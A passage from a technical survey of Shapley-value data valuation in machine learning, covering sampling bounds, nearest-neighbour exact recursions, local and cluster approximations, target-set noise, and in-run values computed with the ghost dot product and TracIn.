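Here $z_j$ is the $j$-th example in the order and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each example's credit is the change in the model's performance after the update on that example. An order of 1,000 patients takes one epoch of training and 1,000 measurements on the target set, instead of 1,000 separate training runs. One epoch usually leaves a model undertrained, so Ghorbani and Zou searched for the learning rate that gave the best model after one epoch. This rate was higher than normal.

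Truncated Monte Carlo and Gradient Shapley agreed well on synthetic data with 1,000 examples, where their correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.80 to 0.88 for a neural network. Agreement was lower on real data: 0.86 and 0.77 on two cancer prediction tasks, 0.62 on clothing photographs and 0.57 on flower photographs. Part of the gap arises because Gradient Shapley computes values for a different learning algorithm, one that sees each example once. It still found planted label errors about as well as truncated Monte Carlo did.

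### How many orders are enough

Each order gives one sample of an example's marginal contribution, so the estimate is an average of independent samples. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, state the standard bound. To get one value within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

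$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders, where $r$ is the width of the interval that contains the marginal contributions. Wu and colleagues set $r = 1$ for accuracy. But adding an example can lower accuracy as well as raise it, so contributions can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The safe choice is $r = 2$, which needs four times as many orders.

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate a patient's value to within one percentage point of accuracy, with 95% confidence. With $r=2$, it needs 73,778 orders. Each order of 1,000 patients takes 1,000 trainings, so the total is about 74 million. This guarantee covers each patient separately. Guaranteeing all 1,000 values at once, by a similar argument in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), takes about 212 million trainings.

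An error of one percentage point is also far too large when the average record is worth only 0.03 points, as in the earlier hospital example. The number of orders grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so reducing the error to 0.03 points would take 82 billion trainings, even for the guarantee that covers one patient at a time.

These figures are pessimistic because the bound allows contributions to range from −1 to 1, while real contributions are mostly tiny. If they had a standard deviation of one percentage point, about 4,300 orders, or 4.3 million trainings, would bring the error down to 0.03 points. That is feasible for a logistic regression that trains in milliseconds, but not for a network that takes an hour to train.

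Sampling noise remains a problem in practice. Wu and colleagues valued images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs, using a simple probabilistic classifier and 1,000 orders. They repeated the calculation 50 times and judged that the estimates varied too much, relative to the values themselves, to be usable in a data market. They propose sampling each subset size separately and taking more samples at the sizes where contributions vary most.

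Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, compared five ways of sampling, with and without shortcuts. The best overall was usually a method that takes evenly spaced values of an inclusion probability $t$ between 0 and 1, includes each other example with probability $t$, and averages the gains. Adding truncation usually reduced the number of trainings. Gradient shortcuts reduced the computation per training but sometimes increased the number of trainings needed, because the approximate scores were noisier. The example-valuation games had only 15 to 22 training examples, so that exact values could be computed for comparison, and the ranking of methods may not hold for thousands of examples.

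### The experiments of 2019

Ghorbani and Zou limited the computation needed for retraining by using simple models, or large pretrained networks in which they retrained only the last layer. To test the values on label errors, they deliberately mislabeled 600 of 3,000 examples in a spam dataset and 100 of 1,000 in each of two photograph datasets, one of flowers and one of clothing. In all three, the mislabeled examples were concentrated among the lowest values, so a person checking from the lowest value up would find them early.

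They also tested damaged inputs instead of damaged labels, adding random noise to 10% of a set of 500 dog and 500 fish photographs. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the noisy images was relative to the clean ones. Each result is an average over ten repeats, with noise added to different images each time.

The medical experiments used UK Biobank, a research database of health records from about 500,000 people. Ghorbani and Zou trained separate logistic regressions for breast cancer and skin cancer, each on 500 patients who were later diagnosed and 500 who were not. The models were 68.7% accurate for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, where guessing would give 50%. They then removed patients one at a time and retrained after each removal. Accuracy fell when they removed the most valuable patients first and rose when they removed the least valuable first. They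 measured accuracy on patients not used in the valuation, so the gain did not come from reusing the target set.

The values also helped to choose new patients. Ghorbani and Zou fitted a second model that predicts a patient's value from the patient's record and diagnosis, and applied it to 2,000 candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted values improved accuracy faster than adding candidates at random or by predicted leave-one-out value. Adding those with the lowest predicted values could lower accuracy.

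Other experiments used a target set from a population unlike the training data. One model learned to classify gender from face photographs in which 21% of the people were women and 5% were Black, while the target set was balanced by sex and skin colour. Removing and reweighting photographs by value, as with the skin-lesion pictures, raised accuracy on held-out target photographs from 84.1% to 91.5%. Every photograph with negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. The same procedure raised accuracy on veterinary notes from a different kind of clinic from 87.5% to 90.1%. Both gains are relative to a model with no adaptation. A model also trained on the labelled target examples used to compute the values would be a stronger baseline.

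### Counting only nearby examples

Recent methods cut the cost by assuming some structure in the data or the model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, assume that the prediction for a target example $t$ depends mainly on a small group of training examples, its support set $N(t)$. For a nearest-neighbour classifier these are the closest training cases. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, they are the cases that reach the same last branching point. The method replaces the utility with

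$$U_t^{\text{local}}(S) = U_t(S \cap N(t))$$

so examples outside the support get zero for that target. With a support of ten examples, there are 1,024 subsets to score instead of $2^n$.

Yang and colleagues also avoid training twice on the same subset. A subset's score counts towards the value of every example in the support, with a plus sign for the examples it contains and a minus sign for the others. Target examples with overlapping supports can also share scores. Yang and colleagues prove that any method that computes these local values exactly must train on each distinct subset at least once, and their algorithm does so exactly once. For larger supports they sample subsets, but still reuse each trained model.

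They ran each method until the estimates stopped moving by more than about 5% on average. This took the following numbers of trainings, in millions:

| Model and data | Random orders | Truncated Monte Carlo | Local Shapley, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, handwritten digits | 1,126 | 65.1 | 0.9 |
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 81.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
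| Graph neural network, citation network | 28.2 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

Truncation alone reduced the work about 17-fold on the digits but hardly at all for the graph neural network, which classifies items partly by the links between them. Local Shapley needed 2.5 to 72 times fewer trainings than truncated Monte Carlo. The reduction was largest for nearest neighbours, a model whose Shapley values can also be computed exactly with a shortcut.

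The stopping rule measures how steady an estimate is, not how accurate it is. After 10,000 samples, another 100 samples typically move a plain average by about a tenth of its remaining error, so an estimate that moves by 5% at that point could still be off by half its value.

The error from ignoring distant examples is at most half the sum of their effects on the contribution being measured, because a distant example comes before the example being valued in only half of all orders. The assumption that distant examples have no effect is not quite true even for a nearest-neighbour classifier. When a random subset lacks a case's ten closest neighbours, the classifier uses more distant ones, which the local version ignores. On the digits, local and ordinary Shapley values correlated at 0.839 with a support of ten and 0.901 with twenty. For the graph neural network the correlation was only 0.516,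 though noise in the ordinary estimates probably accounts for some of the gap.

The support also has to suit the model. When Yang and colleagues gave the graph neural network supports taken from a decision tree or from nearest neighbours, the correlation fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, slightly below the 0.164 for supports picked at random. For an ordinary deep network, where every example affects parameters that all predictions share, they suggest using the nearest examples in the network's internal representation as the support, but none of their four test models is such a network.

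Local values were better for selecting data than ordinary Shapley values. A classifier trained on the top 10% of the digits by local value was 70.4% accurate, against 60.0% for the top 10% by ordinary value. Selecting by values from random supports gave 64.1%, so the ordinary estimates were a weak baseline in this test.

A follow-up, *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps a separate value for each pair of training and target examples. When a new target example arrives, the method estimates its values from those of similar targets in milliseconds. A new training example changes only the values for targets whose supports it alters.

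### Training a network to predict the values

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, train a second network that takes a target example and a label and outputs a value for every training example. This works because the Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem. Suppose each subset's utility is approximated by adding up one number per member:

$$U(S) \approx U(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

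If the squared errors have weights proportional to $1/\left[\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)\right]$ and the numbers must sum to $U(D)-U(\emptyset)$, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. Sun and colleagues train their network to minimise this weighted error across many subsets and target examples, so they don't need true Shapley values for training. Their utility is the model's confidence in a given label.

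Once trained, the network needs only one pass for each new target example, but training it still requires models trained on many subsets. The experiments used only 100 training images. On handwritten digits, the basic version took 2,353 seconds, compared with 15,731 for truncated Monte Carlo. The fastest version, which groups the images by label and splits each group's total equally among its images, took 183 seconds. Its error bound assumes that a group's contribution does not depend on which other groups are present. This rules out redundancy between groups, and accounting for redundancy is a main reason for using Shapley values.

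Sun and colleagues tested their values by removing the images with the highest values for a given target image, retraining, and measuring how much the model's loss on that target rose. They did not compare their values with exact ones. With 10% of the digits removed, the loss reached 4.01 for the basic version of their method, 5.16 for the fastest version and 0.50 for truncated Monte Carlo. This test favours the new method in two ways. First, its values were specific to each target image, while the competing values measured usefulness for the whole test set. Second, with ten classes and 100 training images, the top 10% is about the size of one class, so a method that ranked images of the target's own class first would do very well.

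### Valuing clusters before examples

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *From Points to Coalitions*, reduce the number of players by sorting the training examples into a tree of clusters, with similar examples together, and estimating Shapley values for the clusters at each level using random orders. They then divide each cluster's value among its subclusters in proportion to what each scores alone. At the bottom, the method either computes exact values within each small cluster or splits the cluster's value equally. One experiment allows bottom clusters of up to 128 images. A cluster that size has $2^{128}$ subsets, so only the equal split is practical, and it gives a mislabelled image the same value as the correctly labelled images in its cluster.

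Xiao and colleagues also change the utility by adding a term that rewards a subset when examples with different labels lie far apart in the model's representation. The values therefore no longer depend only on performance on the target set. Their error bound compares the estimates with what the same tree procedure would give without sampling noise, so it does not bound how far the estimates are from the ordinary Shapley values.

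The cluster method was between 3.6 and 5.4 times faster than Monte Carlo Shapley on four datasets, though the abstract claims valuation up to 100 times faster. On a census income dataset, the cluster method took 21 minutes, Monte Carlo took 94 and the Banzhaf value took 13. Training on the top 30% of that dataset gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 84.4% with the cluster method, 82.8% with Monte Carlo values and 75.9% with random selection. Monte Carlo took 47.5 hours on the largest dataset, which had 45 million examples. Retraining after each example in even one complete order would have required about 260 trainings a second in that time, so the Monte Carlo values there must be very rough.

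### Which model the values describe

Even with these shortcuts, the values describe how a learning algorithm behaves on average rather than any particular trained model. The hospital's finished model supplies at most one of the scores, $U(D)$, and the others come from models that the hospital won't use.

Changing the algorithm changes the values. On synthetic data with a curved relationship between inputs and labels, Ghorbani and Zou note that examples that improve a neural network can harm a linear model. Their rankings of 22 health centres also differed considerably between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. But if the utility averages over the randomness of training, the values stay the same when the hospital retrains its network with a new random seed, even if the new network makes different mistakes.

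Suppose one of these networks misses a patient's heart disease, and a doctor wants to know which training records caused the error. She can estimate the Shapley values again with that patient as the whole target set. The new values show which records tend to help or hurt the prediction for this patient when the same algorithm trains on random parts of the data, but the network that made the mistake may have learned it from other records.

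## Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Most of the computation for a Shapley value goes into retraining, which a K-nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't need because it only stores the labelled examples. To classify a new case, it finds the K stored examples closest to that case and uses the share of them with a given label as the probability of that label. If four of the five patients most similar to a new patient developed heart disease, a classifier with K = 5 gives the new patient a risk of 80%.

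Only the order of the distances affects the prediction. Doubling every distance, for example, leaves the same K neighbours. So for any one target example, a single list of training labels ranked by distance determines the utility of every subset. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, used this property to compute the exact Shapley values of all $N$ training examples in roughly the time it takes to sort them.

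### The recursion

Fix one target example and number the training examples from 1 (nearest) to $N$ (farthest). Let $r_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the same label as the target and 0 otherwise. The utility of a subset is the classifier's confidence in the right label:

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} r_{(k)}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ belongs to the $k$-th closest member of $S$. With K = 1, this is simply the accuracy on the target example.

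The calculation starts with the farthest example, which counts as a neighbour only if it arrives among the first K. If there are at least K training examples, this happens with probability $K/N$ in a random order of arrival, and the example then adds $r_N/K$. Its value is therefore $\phi_N = r_N/N$.

The next step compares examples $i$ and $i+1$, which are adjacent in the ranking, by adding each separately to any set of other examples. If the set already contains K examples closer than $i$, neither becomes a neighbour and the utility stays the same. If it contains fewer than K, either one becomes a neighbour and displaces the same example, if any, so the two utilities differ by $(r_i - r_{i+1})/K$.

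The difference between the two Shapley values is this amount times the probability that a random set contains fewer than K of the $i-1$ closer examples. For the Shapley value, a random set includes each example with probability $t$, where $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The number of closer examples in the set is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $i-1$, so it is below K with probability $\min(K,i)/i$. This gives the recursion:

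$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{r_i - r_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

Take K = 1 and four training examples whose labels, nearest first, are right, wrong, right and right for the target. The computer works from the bottom row of this table to the top:

| Training example | Label | Calculation | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | right | −1/4 + 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
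| 2 | wrong | 1/4 − 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 1/4 + 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (farthest) | right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley values sum to 1, the accuracy of the full classifier on this target. Example 2 lowers the accuracy when it is added before example 1 but after at least one of the others, which happens in a quarter of all orders. Leave-one-out does not detect the wrong label because example 1, which ranks above example 2, is always present.

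After sorting, the recursion takes one step per example, so sorting dominates the running time, which grows as $N \log N$. By linearity, a training example's value for a target set is the average of its values for each target example. With K = 1 on one machine, Jia and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds per target example to value the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, 11 seconds for a million images from ImageNet and 203 seconds for ten million Flickr photographs. At that speed, valuing the million images against 1,000 target images would take about three hours.

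Most of the value for a given target goes to its closest neighbours, so distant examples can be given a value of zero. Doing this beyond the nearest $1/\varepsilon$ examples (or the nearest K, if that is more) changes no value by more than $\varepsilon$. A search method that finds close neighbours without sorting the whole list made the calculation three to five times faster at an error of 0.1. That error is not small, since only about the ten nearest examples keep any value for each target.

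### Soft labels, weights and thresholds

The original utility is flawed for subsets with fewer than K examples. With K = 5 and one correctly labelled example, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1, but the formula divides by five and gives a score of 1/5. Adding a wrongly labelled example leaves the score at 1/5, although the probability falls to 1/2. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide by the number of neighbours present and give the empty set the accuracy of random guessing. Their recursion takes the same time as the original and was better at detecting wrong labels on most of their datasets. In the four-example game with two classes, the correction lowers every value by 1/8, to 5/8, −3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1/2, the improvement over random guessing.

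Many nearest-neighbour classifiers give closer neighbours more weight, which breaks the recursion. The weights must be rescaled to sum to one for each set of neighbours, so an example's contribution differs in almost every subset. Jia and colleagues had to enumerate the possible neighbour sets, which takes time that grows as $N^K$. In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) scored only whether the predicted class is right, which removes the rescaling, and rounded the weights to eight levels. The value of an example then depends on how many subsets have their vote flipped when it is added. Because rounded weights add up to only a few different totals, their algorithm can count these subsets in time that grows as $N^2$, or $N^{1.5}$ for an approximation that ignores distant neighbours.

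The weighted values were tested on 13 datasets, with 10% of the labels flipped in each. The score was the probability that a flipped example ranks below a clean one. The weighted values scored higher than the unweighted ones on all 13 datasets, averaging 0.86 against 0.77. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for Weighted $k$-Nearest Neighbors*, Zhang, Liu and Gionis have since reduced the computing time for weighted values to nearly linear by duplicating data points. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) covers exact weighted values for predicting a number instead of a class.

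Another version replaces the K nearest examples with all examples inside a fixed radius of the target. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, showed that its values need no sorting. Whether an example lies inside the radius does not depend on the other examples, and an example outside it has a value of zero. Suppose $n$ examples lie inside, $p$ is the share of correct labels among those other than $i$, and $c$ is the score with no neighbours. If example $i$ arrives first, it changes the score from $c$ to $r_i$. If it arrives after $k$ others, it changes the score by $(r_i - p)/(k+1)$ on average. Its value is therefore

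$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[(r_i - c) + (r_i - p)\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

If the radius covers the nearest three of the four examples and $c = 1/2$, the values are 0.31, −0.44, 0.31 and 0. The two correctly labelled examples inside the radius get the same value, although one is closer. The running time grows linearly with $N$, and Wang and colleagues found the radius version about 30% faster than the sorting version on large datasets. The radius version detected flipped labels about as well, scoring higher on five of 13 datasets and lower on eight, by at most 0.057.

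The fixed radius also makes privacy easier to protect. The value of a patient's record depends on everyone else's records, so a data owner who sees the value can try to infer whether a particular person is in the dataset. Wang and colleagues built such an attack on ordinary nearest-neighbour values. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.77 on one dataset but below 0.6 in about two thirds of the settings they tried.

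Their defence adds random noise to the counts behind the threshold values. One person's record can change each count by at most one, so modest noise is enough for differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any single record can affect what is released. Ordinary nearest-neighbour values can change by much more than their size when one record is added, so they need far more noise. At a strict privacy setting, detecting flipped labels with the noisy threshold values still scored 0.82 to 0.93 on three datasets, while using ordinary values with noise scored about 0.5. The guarantee covers only the noisy values, and it does not protect the people in the target set.

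The detection scores in these papers depend heavily on the setup. For the same ordinary method on CIFAR-10, with K = 5 and 10% of labels flipped, Wang and colleagues report 0.991 and Wang, Mittal and Jia report 0.684. One experiment used cosine distance and the other Euclidean distance, and other settings may also have differed. The gap between the two scores is larger than most of the differences between the variants.

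### Using the values for a larger model

Distances between raw pixels or words mean little, so for images and text people usually measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes for each input. They then use nearest-neighbour values calculated from the embeddings in place of values for the larger model they plan to train. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) bases a market design on this substitution.

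Strictly, the values measure how much each example contributes to the nearest-neighbour classifier. Using them for a larger model assumes that the same examples help both. The values don't capture what an example would teach the larger model about how to represent its inputs, or any effect of the optimiser, since a nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't use one. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, say that the embedding network should have been trained on data other than the examples being valued. Otherwise those examples have already helped to set the distances used to value them.

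Wang and colleagues defend the substitution by noting that, under certain conditions, a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow. Jia and colleagues found it competitive on embeddings of real images. With five neighbours it was 84% accurate on ImageNet, against 82% for logistic regression, though on CIFAR-10 it was 80% accurate, against 87%. But two equally accurate models can depend on different training examples for their accuracy, so neither argument shows that values computed for one model hold for the other.

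The practical evidence for nearest-neighbour values is better. Wu, Sun and colleagues found wrong labels in clothing photographs more quickly with them than with truncated Monte Carlo or leave-one-out values computed for the actual network. They also valued 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection against digits from another collection, USPS, and trained a logistic regression on those with positive values. Accuracy on separate USPS digits rose from 31.7% to 47.0%. Truncated Monte Carlo values raised it to 44.9%, and leave-one-out values lowered it to 29.4%. When they removed low-valued records from census data, truncated Monte Carlo did slightly better. Five embedding networks gave similar results for finding wrong labels.

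These tests mostly measure whether the values separate good data from bad. A wrong label usually differs from the labels of nearby points, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can detect it even if the larger model values its data differently. The supplement to the published version of *Scalability vs. Utility* (2021) directly compares nearest-neighbour values with estimated Shapley values for a neural network. The training set was 1,000 MNIST images, some of them altered to fool a classifier, and the target set was 100 altered images. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.08. Averaging the values within 100 groups of similar Shapley value raised it to 0.22.

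This result only weakly supports the substitution, but the test was hard. The target set was unusual, and estimated Shapley values for neural networks can change almost completely with the random seed, as they did in the *Data Banzhaf* experiments. If the reference values here were equally noisy, even a perfect substitute would have correlated poorly with them.

The sign of a nearest-neighbour value is also unreliable. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) sorted the training sentences of SST-2, a sentiment dataset, into 20 equal groups by value and removed one group at a time. Removing some groups with positive values improved the nearest-neighbour classifier, so deleting only the examples with negative values can leave harmful ones in the data. The values are too high partly because the original utility gives zero to the empty set, which means they include credit for accuracy that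 guessing would have achieved.

### Noise in the target set

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, tested how noise in the target set affects the values. They generated two overlapping classes of points in a plane and computed soft-label values with K = 5. They added random noise to the positions of the target points, leaving their labels and the training data unchanged, and recomputed the values. They also ran the experiment on six real datasets, including speech sounds, credit card defaults and newsgroup posts.

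As the noise grew, the values moved towards zero and varied less, and fewer of them were positive. Their average fell because the values sum to the classifier's gain over guessing (the efficiency axiom), and this gain shrinks when noise makes the target points harder to classify.

The rest of the change occurs because moving a target point reorders its nearest training examples, and their values depend on that order. In the four-example game, a small move that swaps the two nearest examples changes their original values from 3/4 and −1/4 to 1/4 and −3/4. The total falls from 1 to 0, even though the training data and the target's label are unchanged.

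Noise shrank the values sharply when the target point was near the boundary between the classes, where its neighbours have mixed labels. A single noisy target point far from the boundary left the spread of the values almost unchanged. With one target point, the number of positive values cannot change, because an example's value is positive exactly when its label matches the target's. With two target points from different classes, each training example helps one and hurts the other, so a change in ranking can turn its total value negative. Noise cut the number of positive values by about 700 when both points were far from the boundary, and by about 500 and 300 in the other two cases. These counts come from pairs of target points, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they measure the effect in a full target set.

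Shen and colleagues propose a correction that separates target points near the boundary from the others, stretches each group's values to match their noise-free spread, and shifts the totals until the share of positive values matches the noise-free share. The corrected values are much closer to the noise-free ones in spread and in the share of positive values. But the method adjusts exactly these two quantities, so the match does not show that individual examples get their original values back. The correction also requires the noise-free values, which could be used directly instead.

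The simpler remedy is to choose a target set whose inputs are as noisy as those the model will meet in use. Adding target examples averages out the random reshuffling but not the shrinkage, which comes from the noise itself. A small clean set may therefore work better than a large noisy one, and *CAVA* still detected faulty labels well with only 50 clean images. The sizes of values computed on target sets with different noise levels are not comparable, even if the training data are the same. A hospital that pays a fixed price per unit of value would pay its patients less if it blurred the target records to protect privacy, and a buyer could add noise to the target set on purpose to pay less.

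Cleanlab, a library for finding errors in datasets, computes nearest-neighbour values with the training set as its own target set, so users don't have to choose or collect a separate one. But any wrong labels are in the target set too. A mislabelled target gives positive value to neighbours with the same wrong label and negative value to correctly labelled ones. Scattered errors do little harm, because most of the targets around them have correct labels. But if one clinic miscodes the same disease in all its records, those records can raise one another's values.

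## Shapley values computed during a single training run

Retraining produces values for a learning algorithm in general, and the nearest-neighbour shortcut produces values for a substitute model. Neither method shows which examples shaped one particular network, such as one that a hospital has trained and now uses. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) proposed In-Run Data Shapley for this purpose. The method trains the model once, treats each update as a small game among the examples in the batch, and adds up each example's Shapley values over all the updates.

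### One update as a game

At update $t$ the network has parameters $\theta_t$ and the computer draws a batch $B$. If only a subset $S$ of the batch took part, the update would be

$$\theta_{t+1}(S) = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and the learning rate $\eta$ already includes the division by the batch size. The utility of $S$ is how far this update lowers the loss on a target example:

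$$U_t(S) = \ell(z_{\text{target}};\theta_t) - \ell(z_{\text{target}};\theta_{t+1}(S))$$

Wang and colleagues define the utility as the change in loss, so their formulas give helpful examples negative values. The formulas here reverse the sign so that helpful examples get positive values, which matches how they describe the values in their experiments.

The batch has already been drawn when the game begins, and the parameters are those of the real run, so $U_t(S)$ has one definite value. This removes the random-seed noise that makes retraining values of neural networks so unstable. But a batch of 16 examples still has 65,536 subsets, and training may take hundreds of thousands of updates, so Wang and colleagues approximate the utility. One update moves the parameters only slightly, so a Taylor expansion describes the change in loss well:

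$$U_t(S) \approx \eta\, g_{\text{target}} \cdot G_S - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, G_S^\top H\, G_S$$

Here $G_S$ is the sum of the gradients in $S$, $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the target example, and $H$ is the Hessian of that loss, which describes how it curves.

The first-order version keeps only the first term. Example $i$ then adds the same amount to every subset, so this amount is its Shapley value:

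$$\phi_i = \eta\, g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_i$$

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the target. At first order, an example's contribution does not depend on the other examples, so leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and every other semivalue give the same number as the Shapley value. The Shapley axioms justify the first-order value but do not distinguish it from these alternatives.

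The second-order version keeps both terms. When $i$ joins a subset, the curvature term changes by an amount that involves $g_i$ itself and its product with every gradient already present. In a random order each other example comes before $i$ half the time, so half of each of those products counts towards $i$. The average is

$$\phi_i = \eta\, g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_i - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H \sum_{j \in B} g_j$$

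### A batch of two examples

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained at a learning rate of 0.1, and the target gradient is $(1, 0.5)$. The batch contains example $a$ with gradient $(2, 0)$ and example $b$ with gradient $(1, -4)$. Their dot products with the target gradient are 2 and −1. Multiplying these by the learning rate gives first-order values of +0.2 and −0.1.

For the second-order values, let the Hessian be the identity matrix, so that the loss curves equally in every direction. The utilities of the subsets are:

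| Examples in the update | First-order utility | Second-order utility |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| $b$ only | −0.1 | −0.185 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.1 | −0.025 |

Example $a$ adds 0.18 if it arrives first and 0.16 if it arrives after $b$, so its value is the average, 0.17. Example $b$ adds −0.185 or −0.205, so its value is −0.195. The formula gives the same values. For $a$, the two gradients sum to $(3, -4)$, whose dot product with $a$'s gradient is 6, and $0.2 - 0.005 \times 6 = 0.17$.

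At first order, the update as a whole lowers the target loss by 0.1, but including curvature shows that it raises the loss by 0.025 because the step is too long. The gradients and learning rate in this example are large for illustration. With a learning rate of 0.001, the curvature correction for $a$ would be about 0.15% of its first-order value.

If $b$ is instead a copy of $a$, the first-order value of each copy stays at 0.2, but the second-order value is 0.16, compared with 0.18 for $a$ alone in the batch. Wang and colleagues present this reduction as a way of sharing value among similar examples anywhere in the training set, but the sum in the formula covers only the current batch. A copy in an earlier batch has only an indirect effect. The model has already learned from it, so the later copy usually has a smaller gradient and a lower value. Copies in the same batch lower each other's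 value only where the loss curves upwards along their gradients, and raise it where the loss curves downwards.

### Adding up the updates

An example's value is zero for any update that didn't use it, so by linearity its value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the updates that did. By efficiency, the exact values of all the examples sum to the total fall in the target loss over training. If the loss on a held-out patient falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the values of the training records sum to 0.5.

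Each game starts from the parameters that the real run reached with all its data, changes one step, and then returns to the real path. A model trained on $S$ alone would have different parameters from the first update on, so Wang and colleagues overstate when they describe the summed utility of $S$ as the change in loss if training had used only $S$. An in-run value measures how much an example helped when the model used it, and does not predict what the finished model would have been like without it.

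Wang and colleagues tested the approximation on one update of GPT-2 with 16 texts in the batch. They estimated the in-run values from 1,000 random orders of the texts and compared them with the formulas' results. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest rate they used in training, and fell to 0.79 at 0.005. The second-order term did not noticeably improve the estimated change in loss, so the practical case for the method depends mostly on the first-order formula.

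### The ghost dot product

The first-order formula requires a separate gradient for each example, which ordinary training doesn't compute. Training finds gradients in a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the network's layers and sums over the batch along the way. The simplest way to get individual gradients is to run one backward pass per example, but this makes training many times slower.

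Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of the gradients. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Let $x_i$ be the layer's input for example $i$, and $e_i$ the gradient of the loss on $i$ with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then the table $x_i e_i^\top$, in which every entry is one element of $x_i$ times one element of $e_i$. The dot product of two such tables simplifies to

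$$\langle x_i e_i^\top,\; x_j e_j^\top \rangle = (x_i \cdot x_j)(e_i \cdot e_j)$$

For example, if $x_1 = (1,2)$, $e_1 = (3,1)$, $x_2 = (2,0)$ and $e_2 = (1,-1)$, both sides equal 4. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but computing the right-hand side takes about 2,000 multiplications and doesn't require building either table.

A normal backward pass already produces $x_i$ and $e_i$ for every example. The procedure for one update is therefore:

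1. Add the target example to the batch and run one backward pass on the combined loss.
2. In each layer, multiply the two small dot products for every pair of a training example and the target.
3. Add the results over the layers and multiply by the learning rate to get the first-order values.
4. Build the parameter update from the stored $x_i$ and $e_i$ of the training examples only, so that the model does not train on the target.

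Wang and colleagues call this the "ghost dot-product" because the individual gradients never exist in memory. They adapted it from research on differential privacy, where a similar trick finds the length of each example's gradient. In language models, the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments the model reads, so the calculation compares every token of one text with every token of the other. For long texts and small layers, building the gradient tables can take less memory than these comparisons, and it still needs only one backward pass.

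The second-order version needs one more backward pass. The vector $H\sum_j g_j$ is the same for every example in the batch, so computing it once per update is enough.

Wang and colleagues measured the speed of GPT-2 training on a single graphics processor:

| Method | Training texts per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
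| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

Computing the first-order values slows training by about 7%, and computing the second-order values makes it about 2.2 times slower. Wang and colleagues report a speedup of more than 30 times over computing separate gradients, but by their own figures the speedup is about 17 times for the first-order values and 19 times for the second-order values.

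Computing in-run Shapley values is fast only under two conditions. The batch and the target examples must fit in memory together; otherwise, the computer has to split the batch and run more backward passes. The engineer must also choose the target set before training starts. If a doctor finds a misdiagnosed patient a month after the hospital trained its network, the hospital has to repeat the training to get in-run values for that patient.

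### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues derived the first-order formula, which they called TracIn, in 2020 without using the Shapley value. They began with training that uses one example per update and credited each example with the fall in the target loss during its own updates. These credits sum to the total fall in loss, as in-run values do. With larger batches, they saw no obvious way to divide the loss change among the examples, so they divided its first-order approximation, which is a sum with one term per example. The Shapley value gives a rule for dividing the exact change, and at first order it gives the same shares. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* notes the match for batches of one. The match is also exact for larger batches if the TracIn formula divides the learning rate by the batch size, as the in-run formula does.

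Pruthi and colleagues considered it impractical to follow every update, because the target has to be known in advance. Their practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

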